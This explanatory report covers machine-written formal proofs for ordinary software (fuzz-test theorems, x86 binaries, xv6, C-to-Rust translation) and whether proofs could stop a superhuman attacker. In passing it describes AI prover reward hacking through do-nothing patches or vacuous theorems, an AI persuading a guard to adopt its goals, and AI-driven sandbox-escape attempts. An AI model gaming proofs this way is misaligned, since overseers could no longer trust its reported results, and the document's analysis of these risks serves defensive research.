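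## Can machine-written proofs extend such guarantees to ordinary software?

A formal proof can close many classes of vulnerability in one program, as the seL4 proof does, but experts have written such proofs for very little of the software people use. In October 2026 Anthropic and the start-up Theorem reported that Claude had written proofs about 123 ordinary open-source libraries in a few weeks. The proofs show that 239 small test programs built on these libraries never crash on any input up to a size limit. Researchers in Singapore replied within weeks that a library can pass this kind of proof and still contain a serious memory error.

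### Why proofs stayed rare

Verification has always needed scarce experts. Theorem's *lf-lean* puts the median for landmark projects at about 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. seL4 was slower, at roughly 435 lines of C per person-year. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* identifies two other obstacles. Old languages such as COBOL may lack the exact mathematical description that any proof must start from, and developers may not adopt verified code even when it exists.

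Someone also has to write the specification, and that is easy to get wrong. If the specification of a sorting function requires only that its output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

AI has helped more with writing code and proving it correct than with supplying the specifications. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, gave language models 423 human-supplied specifications in the proof language Lean and asked for code that met each one, with a proof that it did. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% of the tasks, with up to 50 model calls per task.

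### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem avoided writing specifications by reusing tests that developers already had. Many open-source projects take part in OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing project. Each participating project supplies a fuzz test, a short function that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the library. A test for a JSON parser might parse the bytes and then free the result.

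Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the team turned such a test into a theorem:

1. A compiler builds the library and the fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that turn a bad memory access or other undefined behavior into a crash.
2. A tool combines the program's machine code with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement to prove. People write no part of this statement by hand.
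3. Claude writes a proof for the proof checker Rocq, which accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, the tool generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The statement says that the program must finish normally, with no memory error or failed assertion, for every input smaller than 64 MB, every response the modeled operating system might give and every layout of memory. Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. For example, a test might compress its input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original. A proof for that test also shows that compression loses no data on these inputs.

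An AI rewarded only for finished proofs could cheat by patching a library until it did nothing and so never crashed. The team therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for audit.

The proof is about machine code, so a compiler error can't invalidate it. Users still have to trust the fuzz test, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and Rocq.

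### 180 million lines of proof

Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof. One JSON parser with 391 lines of C needed about 630,000, or roughly 1,600 per line of C, compared with 23 for seL4. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the parser's proof also has to cover the fuzz test and the parts of the standard C library compiled into the program.

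Nobody has to read these proofs, so their length matters mainly because longer proofs take more tokens (the units of text a model processes) to produce. Token use is still a constraint, and Lim and colleagues list reducing it among the improvements the method needs, along with reusing proofs when several programs contain the same code.

Trying to prove the theorems also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely generate. In a smaller comparison, random tests missed five of seven planted bugs. Seven bugs are too few to give a reliable rate, but the hundreds of real ones also suggest that testing misses many bugs.

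### What the theorems leave out

Each theorem applies to one particular RISC-V program that runs in a single thread with a fixed memory budget, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, inside larger programs that often use several threads. Where Claude had to patch a library, the proof covers the patched version. Outsiders can't yet check all the results because the proofs for only 32 of the 123 libraries are public.

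Lim and colleagues object most strongly to the use of a fuzz test as a specification. Their example is a small library that reads data from a stream in pieces. It keeps track of its position in the data, and before each read it limits the requested length:

```
if (len > capacity)
    len = capacity;
copy(buffer, data + position, len);
position = position + len;
```

The limit should be the number of bytes left, *capacity* − *position*. If a program requests 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream, the first read stays within the data and moves the position to 40. A second request for 40 bytes also passes the test, because 40 is less than 64, and the library copies positions 40 to 79. The last 16 bytes lie beyond the end of the data.

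The library's fuzz test opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read the position is 0, so the limit is correct and the no-crash theorem is true. Any ordinary program that reads twice still triggers the error.

To find out how common such gaps might be, Lim and colleagues counted the functions that each library offers to other programs and the share that its fuzz test calls. That share averaged 22.1% across 29 of the libraries with public proofs, with 58.0% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for the JSON library cJSON. These figures probably understate the protection, because fuzz tests tend to call the functions that receive outside data, which are the ones attackers can reach, and each of those may use a lot of internal code. However, a test that calls every function may still call them in only one order.

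### An x86 program from start to finish

The restriction to RISC-V may be temporary. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what is believed to be the first published proof about a complete run of a Linux program on an x86 processor with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The security companies Zellic and V12 started the project in mid-September and announced the result on October 30.

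x86 has a much more complicated instruction set than RISC-V, and glibc does far more work before a program's own code begins. For a simple C program, about ten times as many distinct instructions run at this stage as in the RISC-V setup. One of them belongs to a function that compares two strings. The RISC-V version has 14 instructions. glibc's version for the processor that Zellic chose has 316, with 45 jumps, because its authors optimized it for speed.

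The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It allows a crash during startup but limits what the program may do before crashing. It assumes the exact processor model of Zellic's test machine, a single thread, and a kernel that never refuses a memory request. These conditions are narrow, and the proof covers far less software than Anthropic's. It matters because it handled x86 and glibc, which looked like the hardest part of moving to ordinary computers, within about six weeks.

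### Models that don't match the code

AI can also write the specification, and then there may be nobody who knows what has been proved. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the fullest account of this danger. Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, and were responding to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked Claude to describe a program in Lean and got 16 bug fixes from a few short prompts.

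Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and recommend the method for finding more, but they deny that it shows the program is correct. When a model rewrites a program in Lean, the result is the model's interpretation of that program. The Lean version may leave out an error path or the possibility that two events overlap, and a proof about it would still pass.

In their example, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines using a published method called Raft. Claude's model passed every formal check, but it was very close to the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd's code. In a model of another system, ZooKeeper, the AI stored votes in a set, where old votes remain, while the real program overwrites them.

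### Theorems that are true but useless

A proof about the right program can also establish nothing of value. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a study by Cornish and colleagues, who gave AI systems deliberately false mathematical steps to translate into Lean. One step was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. One system's translation added the condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated statement is vacuously true and can be proved despite the error.

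No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, because the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, so the false step, which assumed 3^x = 5, became a provable theorem. A security theorem would fail in the same way if it assumed that the attacker sends a message of negative length, because every program would satisfy it. An AI rewarded for completing proofs has a reason to weaken the statement when the intended one is hard to prove.

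The table gives the rates that Tolmach and Klaus collected from other researchers' tests.

| What the AI wrote | Passed the formal check | Faithful to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Models of real systems | Nearly 100% | About 46% |
| Graduate-level statements in Lean | 89.5% | 60.5% |

Having a second AI review the specifications catches only some of the errors. In a test on specifications of Rust programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. The systems tested worked without a person to review the specification, and newer models may do better. But the formal check would not show the improvement, because a specification can pass it whether or not it captures what the program is meant to do.

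Anthropic's own project had a more encouraging result. Claude also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. To test that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 0.05%, about 850 programs, are edge cases of the kind an attacker would look for, but the team knows what they all are.

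### How to get a better specification

Proofs about machine code address the first half of this critique. The theorem contains the program's actual bytes, so nobody has to trust an AI's translation of the program. Similarly, for proofs about source code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend using a mechanical translator to produce the model, so that fixing one of its rules corrects every translation that used it. Developers can then run the model and the program on the same random inputs and look for differences.

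Answering the second half requires improving the statement itself. Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz test with a "verification harness", which reads its input as a list of operations, such as open, read and close, and skips any that a correct program would not perform at that point. Every legal sequence of calls, including two reads in a row, corresponds to some input. A proof for all inputs would therefore cover every program that uses the library properly.

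AI agents wrote such harnesses for 29 libraries, and people reviewed them. The harnesses call 89.3% of the libraries' functions on average, and the team found new bugs by using them for ordinary testing. Proving them will be harder than proving fuzz tests. A program may read any number of times, so its proof needs a fact that stays true after every call, whereas the proof of a test with one read only has to cover that read. In the example, the fact is that the position never exceeds the capacity, which the faulty limit violates. Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as a challenge but have not proved them.

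Theorem writes specifications for whole kinds of task. A person might define once what it means for any translated program to match its original, and a tool would then generate the exact statement for each program. Theorem tested this on 1,276 statements from a textbook, which AI translated from Rocq into Lean with proofs that the two versions matched. The AI completed 97% by itself, and completed the rest after people had solved six hard cases in about 15 hours. This works well where the original defines what is correct, but it doesn't help with new software, which has no original.

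In Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), people guided the specifications, and AI agents proved security properties of the messaging app Signal's code that go well beyond the absence of crashes. One is that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that users have to trust, roughly three times as many lines as seL4 has in C. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the result covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

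Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks even proofs about machine code leave a huge amount to trust, because the models of the processor and of Linux may be wrong. Keles wants people to name the property they proved instead of calling software "formally verified". That would help, because the label relied on a small community whose members checked each other's work. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of software with that label a thousandfold, far more than those experts can review.

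### Translating C into safe Rust

Developers could instead have AI translate old C code into Rust and let the compiler enforce memory safety. A direct translation achieves little, as this function for clearing a buffer shows (in simplified form):

```
void clear(char *buf, int n);            // C
unsafe fn clear(buf: *mut u8, n: i32);   // direct translation
fn clear(buf: &mut [u8]);                // safe Rust
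```

The second line keeps C's unchecked pointer and therefore C's errors. Existing tools such as C2Rust can produce such code automatically. To write the third line, a translator has to determine that `n` is the length of `buf` and that no other part of the program uses the buffer at the same time. C programmers often record these facts only in a comment, or not at all.

DARPA started a program called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) in 2024 to automate this step. It combines language models with conventional program analysis and aims to produce Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write. Late that year, researchers at Berkeley used a system called Syzygy to translate Zopfli, a compression program of about 3,000 lines, into safe Rust. They checked the result by running both versions on the same inputs. At about the same time, Fromherz and Protzenko produced a much larger safe Rust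 program, an 80,000-line cryptographic library. But the original was already formally verified and used a restricted style of C, so it contained few of the tangled pointers that make ordinary C difficult to translate.

Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these sizes are the minimum of what is possible now. Industry is also interested. OpenNET lists a project by Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, to develop its own C-to-Rust translator.

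Translating a program into Rust has one large advantage over proving the finished program safe, which is that the compiler rechecks memory safety whenever a developer changes the code. A proof about machine code no longer applies after even one instruction changes, and an AI has to repair it. However, Rust does not rule out crashes, and a faithful translation preserves every flaw in the program's logic.

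Theorem's method could in principle replace the tests that Syzygy relied on with a proof that the C and Rust versions behave alike. The proof would have to exclude inputs that make the C program corrupt memory, because the Rust version should behave differently on those inputs.

### A rough estimate for an operating system or browser

The best starting point for an estimate is the proof of xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to write a proof that the whole kernel is correct, which took 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. Unlike the finished seL4 proofs, this one covers a kernel that runs on several processor cores. It also covers the file system and recovery from a power failure. It doesn't rule out data leaks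 between programs or guarantee that the system will ever respond.

People still did a lot of the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan and many of the specifications, and their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as their paper. If both worked full-time, the project took a little over half a person-year, including the framework they built for it, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4.

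Suppose a mainstream operating system has 30 million lines of code, about 4,500 times as many as xv6. The following figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Assumption | Human effort in person-years |
|---|---|
| seL4's rate, without AI | 69,000 |
| Theorem's median rate, without AI | 12,000 |
| xv6's rate, if effort grows in proportion to size | 2,500 |
| xv6's rate, if effort grows with the square of size | 11 million |

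At xv6's ratio, the proof would have about 7 billion lines, or 40 times what Claude wrote for Anthropic's project. Producing it would take a large but not absurd amount of computing. A proof that the system never crashes would be shorter. Anthropic's proofs needed about 33 lines per machine instruction, compared with about 180 for xv6.

The last two rows of the table differ by a factor of 4,500, so the estimate depends mostly on how effort grows with the size of the system. The assumption that effort grows with the square of size comes from Heiser's rule for seL4. If engineers can divide the system into pieces with clear rules between them, effort should grow more nearly in proportion to size. Theorem's experience supports dividing the work. Its AI never succeeded when it had to handle more than nine connected statements at once, but it could complete the whole textbook by treating earlier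 results as settled. Linux and Chromium were not designed for such divisions, so developers might have to reorganize much of the code first.

Both figures for xv6 also leave out some work. A real operating system controls thousands of kinds of devices, and a proof needs a model of each one. A browser is about as large and includes a compiler that turns each website's scripts into machine code while the page is open, so the proof would have to cover every program the compiler might produce. Developers change both kinds of software every day.

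A browser maker could start with components like the image and font readers that Chromium has moved to Rust. These are fairly self-contained and resemble the libraries for which Claude wrote proofs in a few weeks.

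## Would a superhuman attacker be stopped?

Even a superhuman attacker can't do what a sound guarantee rules out. But the attacker can look for an assumption behind the guarantee that is false for the real machine. Most people who have written about such attackers accept both points. They disagree about how many false assumptions a careful design contains and who would find them first.

### The argument for closure

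A program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly never loses. A superhuman opponent does no better against it than a child, because the program has a good reply to every legal move. The argument for closing attack spaces applies the same reasoning to software. It has five premises:

1. In the mathematical model of the system, no input leads to a violation of the specification.
2. The real machine behaves like the model wherever the attacker can affect it.
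3. The trusted base, such as the compiler and the proof checker, works correctly.
4. Anything the users would call a break-in violates the specification.
5. The guarantee covers every route to the things the users want to protect.

If all five premises are true, no attacker can break in, however intelligent. A successful attack would have to go through covered software (premise 5) and violate the specification (premise 4). Since the machine matches the model and the trusted base works, the same violation would occur in the model, which premise 1 rules out.

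A proof establishes only the first premise. The others are claims about the world, and each has been false somewhere. Rowhammer and Spectre exploit hardware behavior that models of the machine left out, and AI systems found errors in the Rust compiler and the eBPF verifier. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten mistakes in the specifications of real libraries, including an encryption library from AWS. It also gives miTLS as an example of poor coverage. Researchers spent ten years developing this verified program for encrypting internet connections, but far more people use OpenSSL, which is unverified.

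### How much a specification has to exclude

*Subversion resistance for free from formal verification*, by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, argues that a complete takeover can be excluded without the list of every possible harm that the fourth premise seems to require. It is enough to forbid one behavior that a program could produce, as in the earlier example of the service that returns only positive numbers. The paper extends this argument to attackers who overwrite stored data or distort a sensor's readings. Either the data didn't matter, or the attacker could use it to push the system outside its specification.

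This works against complete control, but attackers often need less. Suppose the service is meant to add positive numbers. If the specification requires only that answers be positive, a service proven to meet it could still have a flaw that lets an attacker turn every answer into 7, which could be disastrous in a payment system. A specification that requires the correct sum would exclude the flaw, so the amount of detail in the specification still matters.

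Chlipala doesn't claim that the argument solves AI safety. A superintelligent system would probably have too much freedom for anyone to specify its behavior concisely, and nobody can yet prove in advance that a learned component won't behave unexpectedly.

### Looking for the false premise

An attacker who can't refute the theorem can still look for a false assumption behind it. *Uncovering Assumptions in Information Security* (Bishop and Armstrong, 2005) lists several that people rarely examine: that administrators won't betray their organization, that a system will behave as configured, and that a patch for one component won't interfere with another. Where such an assumption is wrong, the system has a vulnerability.

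Whether defenses would stop a superhuman attacker is the main concern of some writers on AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder skill is "defending against mistakes in your own assumptions". For example, a website that stores only scrambled passwords depends less on the assumption that nobody will read its password file.

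*AI safety mindset* describes a programmer who invents a fast cipher and imagines an adversary giving up after seeing its random-looking output. A determined adversary would keep searching until the cipher broke. A superhuman one might also test assumptions that nobody has written down, such as that reading one row of memory leaves the next row unchanged. Few software designers would have thought to state that assumption before 2014.

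The founder of OpenZeppelin, a library for blockchain programs, similarly warns in *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security* that unknown unknowns "can (and usually will) lead to catastrophic software failures". That warning draws on experience with blockchains when they were new and programmers did not yet understand them well, so it is weaker evidence about something as familiar as an array.

Some attacks don't exploit a technical flaw. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* describes a scenario in which an AI uses a convincing but wrong argument to persuade someone inside an impregnable fortress to adopt its goals. A specification that ruled this out would have to distinguish good reasons for changing one's mind from bad ones. The post concludes that fully solving security would be about as hard as giving an AI the right goals.

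### Can designers find their own assumptions?

*How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk*, a forum post by someone with a doctorate in computer science, argues that unhackable systems are "very possible". Vulnerabilities "are not omnipresent: someone has to put them there", so a careful designer can leave them out. This argument works well for coding mistakes but poorly for hardware. The Rowhammer flaw in memory chips, for example, was an unintended result of packing leaky cells closely together.

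Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* argues that writing a specification exposes hidden assumptions, because the people writing it have to name everyone the system trusts and every property it must preserve. The company sells this service, but the bugs that the seL4 team found while writing its proof support the claim. The method is less useful for things the model leaves out, such as the processor state that seL4 once failed to clear.

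Another reply is to extend the proof to the hardware. In a discussion of Rowhammer, Omohundro, a researcher who favors provably safe AI, calls the existing fixes a "cat and mouse game that the attackers are winning" and wants designers to prove that chips behave as intended. Such a proof would replace an assumption about bits with assumptions about electric charge and manufacturing. That would help if engineers can test the new assumptions better, but some assumptions about the physical world would always remain.

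Even a superhuman attacker has to act through whatever access it has, and that access limits which of these assumptions matter. Someone who can only send messages to a server has few ways to disturb its memory cells. Someone who runs code on the server has more, and someone holding the chip has more still.

### Ten assumptions at 99%

If a guarantee depends on ten independent assumptions, each 99% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%. The meaning of this figure depends on where the 99% comes from.

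If a failure probability describes how often something goes wrong in ordinary use, it is a poor guide to what happens under attack, because the attacker can cause the rare event. As *Security is Hard*, a lecture slide from Columbia University, puts it, "Your adversary is creating improbabilities." Suppose two operations happen in a dangerous order once in a million times. An attacker who can try a million times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and may also be able to improve the odds of each attempt. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a Firefox flaw that depended on this kind of timing. The AI-generated test sent the browser thousands of certificate hashes, which slowed down a copying operation and made the bad timing easier to hit.

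The 99% might instead be experts' confidence that an assumption is true. The chance of a break-in is then the chance that at least one assumption is false, 9.6%, multiplied by the chance that the attacker finds and exploits it. If a human team would succeed 5% of the time when there is something to find, the chance of a break-in is about 0.5% (9.6% × 5%). For a superhuman attacker who always succeeds in those cases, it is 9.6%. Greater intelligence can't raise it, because in the other 90.4% of cases there is nothing to find. This is the main advantage over a mitigation, which leaves a real flaw for a better attacker to exploit.

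The calculation leaves out assumptions that nobody has listed, and it covers only one system. The table shows how the result changes, again with a 99% chance that each assumption holds.

| Situation | Chance that every assumption holds |
|---|---|
| Ten independent assumptions | 90.4% |
| Ten assumptions that all hold or all fail together | 99% |
| Ten listed and 59 unlisted independent assumptions | 50% |
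| Ten separate systems with ten independent assumptions each | 37% |

The last row matters if the attacker can choose among ten targets and needs only one. The 50% row is closest to what writers on AI risk fear. With dozens of unwritten assumptions, a system could have an even chance of a hole, even though its designers had good reason to trust each assumption they wrote down.

Shared causes of failure can make it more likely that all the assumptions hold. Suppose one team reviewed all ten. If it understood the hardware correctly, which is 95% likely, they all hold. If it didn't, each independently has only an 80% chance of holding. Each assumption is still 99% likely to hold overall (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8), but the chance that all ten hold rises to about 95.5%, because the failures tend to occur together.

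A backup defense is less useful if it depends on the same assumptions as the first. If two defenses each have a 9.6% chance of containing a false assumption, and these chances are independent, the chance that both are faulty is 0.9%. If they depend on the same ten assumptions, it is 9.6%. For example, one flaw in the processor could defeat both a memory-safe program and the verified kernel it runs on.

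Nobody has measured the 99%. seL4's developers stated their assumptions with unusual care, but at least one, about caches, turned out to be false. The 99% figure is useful mainly for seeing which changes would matter most. If each of ten assumptions were 99.9% likely to hold instead of 99%, the chance that all ten hold would rise to 99%, but reducing the number of unlisted assumptions could matter more.

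### Proved and conjectured guarantees

Some guarantees hold within their model no matter how much computing power the attacker has. Once a database has parsed a query, a bound value can't change the query's structure. A program can't widen a CHERI capability under the processor's rules.

Most cryptography offers a weaker guarantee. For example, a software maker signs an update with a secret key so that computers can recognize a genuine one. In principle, an attacker could forge the signature by trying every possible key. That would take far too long, as would every better method published so far, but nobody has proved that no fast method exists.

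Cryptographers prove theorems about such schemes, usually of the form "anyone who can forge a signature quickly can also solve this mathematical problem quickly". Confidence in the scheme then rests on one well-studied problem being hard. Its hardness is still a conjecture, and experts can be wrong about such conjectures, as they were about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI refuted in October 2026.

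A superhuman attacker could defeat a guarantee that rests on an unproved conjecture by discovering new mathematics, without finding any fault in the software or hardware. A proved guarantee is not vulnerable to this, though its assumptions about the machine can still fail.

A few cryptographic schemes have full proofs of security. In a one-time pad, the sender shifts each letter of a message by a random amount, using a secret list of shifts that is as long as the message and never reused. If an attacker intercepts "QXJ", exactly one list would have produced it from "YES", and exactly one from any other three-letter message. All the lists are equally likely, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns only the length of the message. But the sender and receiver must share a secret list as long as everything they will ever send, so nearly everyone uses schemes whose security is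 conjectured instead.

Real systems often combine the two kinds. A device with a proved kernel might accept any update that carries the maker's signature. An attacker who could forge that signature could replace the kernel, and the proof would not apply to the new code.

### Mozilla's case that defenders will win

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, expects defenders to win by a different route. In April 2026 it released fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had helped find. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* declares that "the defects are finite" and that developers will finally be able to find them all. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the developers have a fix.)

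Mozilla argues that attackers used to benefit from flaws that people could find and machines couldn't. An attacker could spend months of expert time looking for one, while defenders could not examine everything that closely. Cheap machine search removes this advantage. Mozilla also rejects the prediction that future models will find kinds of vulnerability beyond human understanding. It says that an elite researcher could have found every flaw it had seen, and that Firefox was designed in modules so that people could reason about it. In a footnote, Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, which would weaken the argument.

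This argument is mainly about finding flaws rather than eliminating whole classes of them. Mozilla says that Rust prevents only certain classes of vulnerability, and that the company can't put all its other work on hold to rewrite decades of C++ code.

Galois, a company that specializes in formal verification, replies directly to Mozilla in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. It points out that defenders have to find every bug because attackers need only one good one. It wants developers to prove critical components correct before release.

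Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), agrees with Mozilla, provided that developers can write patches and deliver them to users quickly. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an October experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, attacked six recent Firefox releases using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files and steal saved passwords. The computing cost about $1,000. Firefox has released updates faster since September, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026), but some delay between publishing a fix and installing it seems unavoidable for open-source software.

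The flaws haven't run out either. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, and it acknowledged in May that more remained. In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla rated them high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). This shows that a program can still contain serious flaws after a major AI search. It doesn't show that Mozilla was wrong, because some of the flaws may have been in new code and seven months is a short time to clean up a browser.

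Mozilla's reasoning about the old gap between people and machines also applies to a gap between two models. An attacker with a much stronger model than the defenders have can again find flaws that the defenders can't. Mozilla's argument is therefore strongest if defenders get the best models first and have time to use them. It gives little reason to expect that they would stop a superhuman attacker who is far ahead of them.

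### A closed route that AI tried

Mozilla's logs contain some direct evidence about whether attack spaces can be closed. Firefox displays each website in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process still has to escape into a privileged one. Researchers had found several escapes that used JavaScript prototypes, shared objects that other objects inherit properties from. An attacker who altered a prototype in the privileged process could change how trusted code behaved.

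Instead of fixing each report separately, Mozilla froze those prototypes by default so that code could no longer alter them. When its staff later read the logs of their AI bug searches, they saw many attempts to escape this way, which the design had stopped.

The same project produced a counterexample. Firefox also has a sandbox called RLBox, which isolates outside libraries from the rest of the process they run in and checks each value that passes from a library to trusted code. One of the AI-assisted reports describes an escape through a gap in those checks, whereas the models failed where Mozilla had made it impossible to alter a prototype.

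This is good evidence that a capable attacker will try a closed route and gain nothing from it. But it comes from only one project, and Mozilla doesn't say how many attempts there were. Mozilla also describes the model as about as good as the best human researchers, so we can't tell from the logs what a much better model would do.

### Researchers who favor proof

Most people who work on formal methods hold a position between these two. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod see "no reason to believe" that AI bug-finding will catch every flaw, while a proof can cover every case. But they don't promise that defenders will win, because they consider full proof infeasible for ordinary software development today. They also worry that people who rely more on AI will lose the skills to understand their own code, a danger similar to the one in Mozilla's footnote.

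*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) criticizes using AI checkers to secure AI-written code. Both the AI that writes the code and the AI that checks it can make mistakes, so rare flaws remain for an attacker with more resources or patience to find. Combining AI with proof looks better in principle, but developers must keep approving specifications and settling ambiguities. Unless the whole process is automatic, those developers are likely to be its weak point. An attacker might find it easier to get a tired developer to approve a bad specification than to find a hole in the proof.

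Chlipala is more hopeful and regards AI bug-finding as an opportunity to improve security, provided developers change how they work and state requirements in formal logic, because ordinary language is ambiguous. Chlipala also expects AI to make rewriting software much cheaper, so that companies could regenerate old programs to meet a new security requirement. That would weaken one of the main objections to closure, that the world has too much old code to replace.

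Writers on AI risk disagree about whether proof would work. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence. They share MIRI's worry about powerful AI but disagree with MIRI about how much of the real world people can put into a specification.

A broader group of experts considers proof less important. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what would do most to secure AI systems. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance, behind research on AI that writes more secure code (fifth) and a national policy to deter theft and sabotage (first).

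### From a few closed classes to all of them

Parameterized queries, memory-safe languages, CHERI and seL4 show that engineers can close some classes of vulnerability. But engineers probably started with the classes that were easiest to define, so their success so far is weak evidence that they could eventually close the rest.

Suppose there are 20 classes of vulnerability, ten with a simple rule and ten without. If engineers start with the simple ones, their first four successes will provide almost no evidence about whether the other ten are difficult or impossible to eliminate, because the successes would look the same in either case.

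The vulnerability classes closed so far have unusually simple rules. Missing authorization has no such general rule, and nobody has a precise rule for when persuasion becomes manipulation.

Some classes of vulnerability are important even though they are easy to define, such as memory errors. There has also been some progress on harder cases, such as cross-site scripting at Google. The seL4 proofs once didn't cover timing leaks at all, and researchers are now trying to prove that the kernel can prevent them. If they succeed, that will be much better evidence that the remaining classes can be eliminated than eliminating another form of injection with a simple rule.

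A claim about all classes of vulnerability includes those nobody has discovered. An engineer who had closed every class known in 2017 would have missed Spectre. A proof of functional correctness can help because it rules out every departure from what the program should do, including kinds that have no name. But it rules out only departures that can occur in its model. If the model omits speculative execution, in which a processor runs code before a test has determined whether it should run, the proof does not rule out Spectre.
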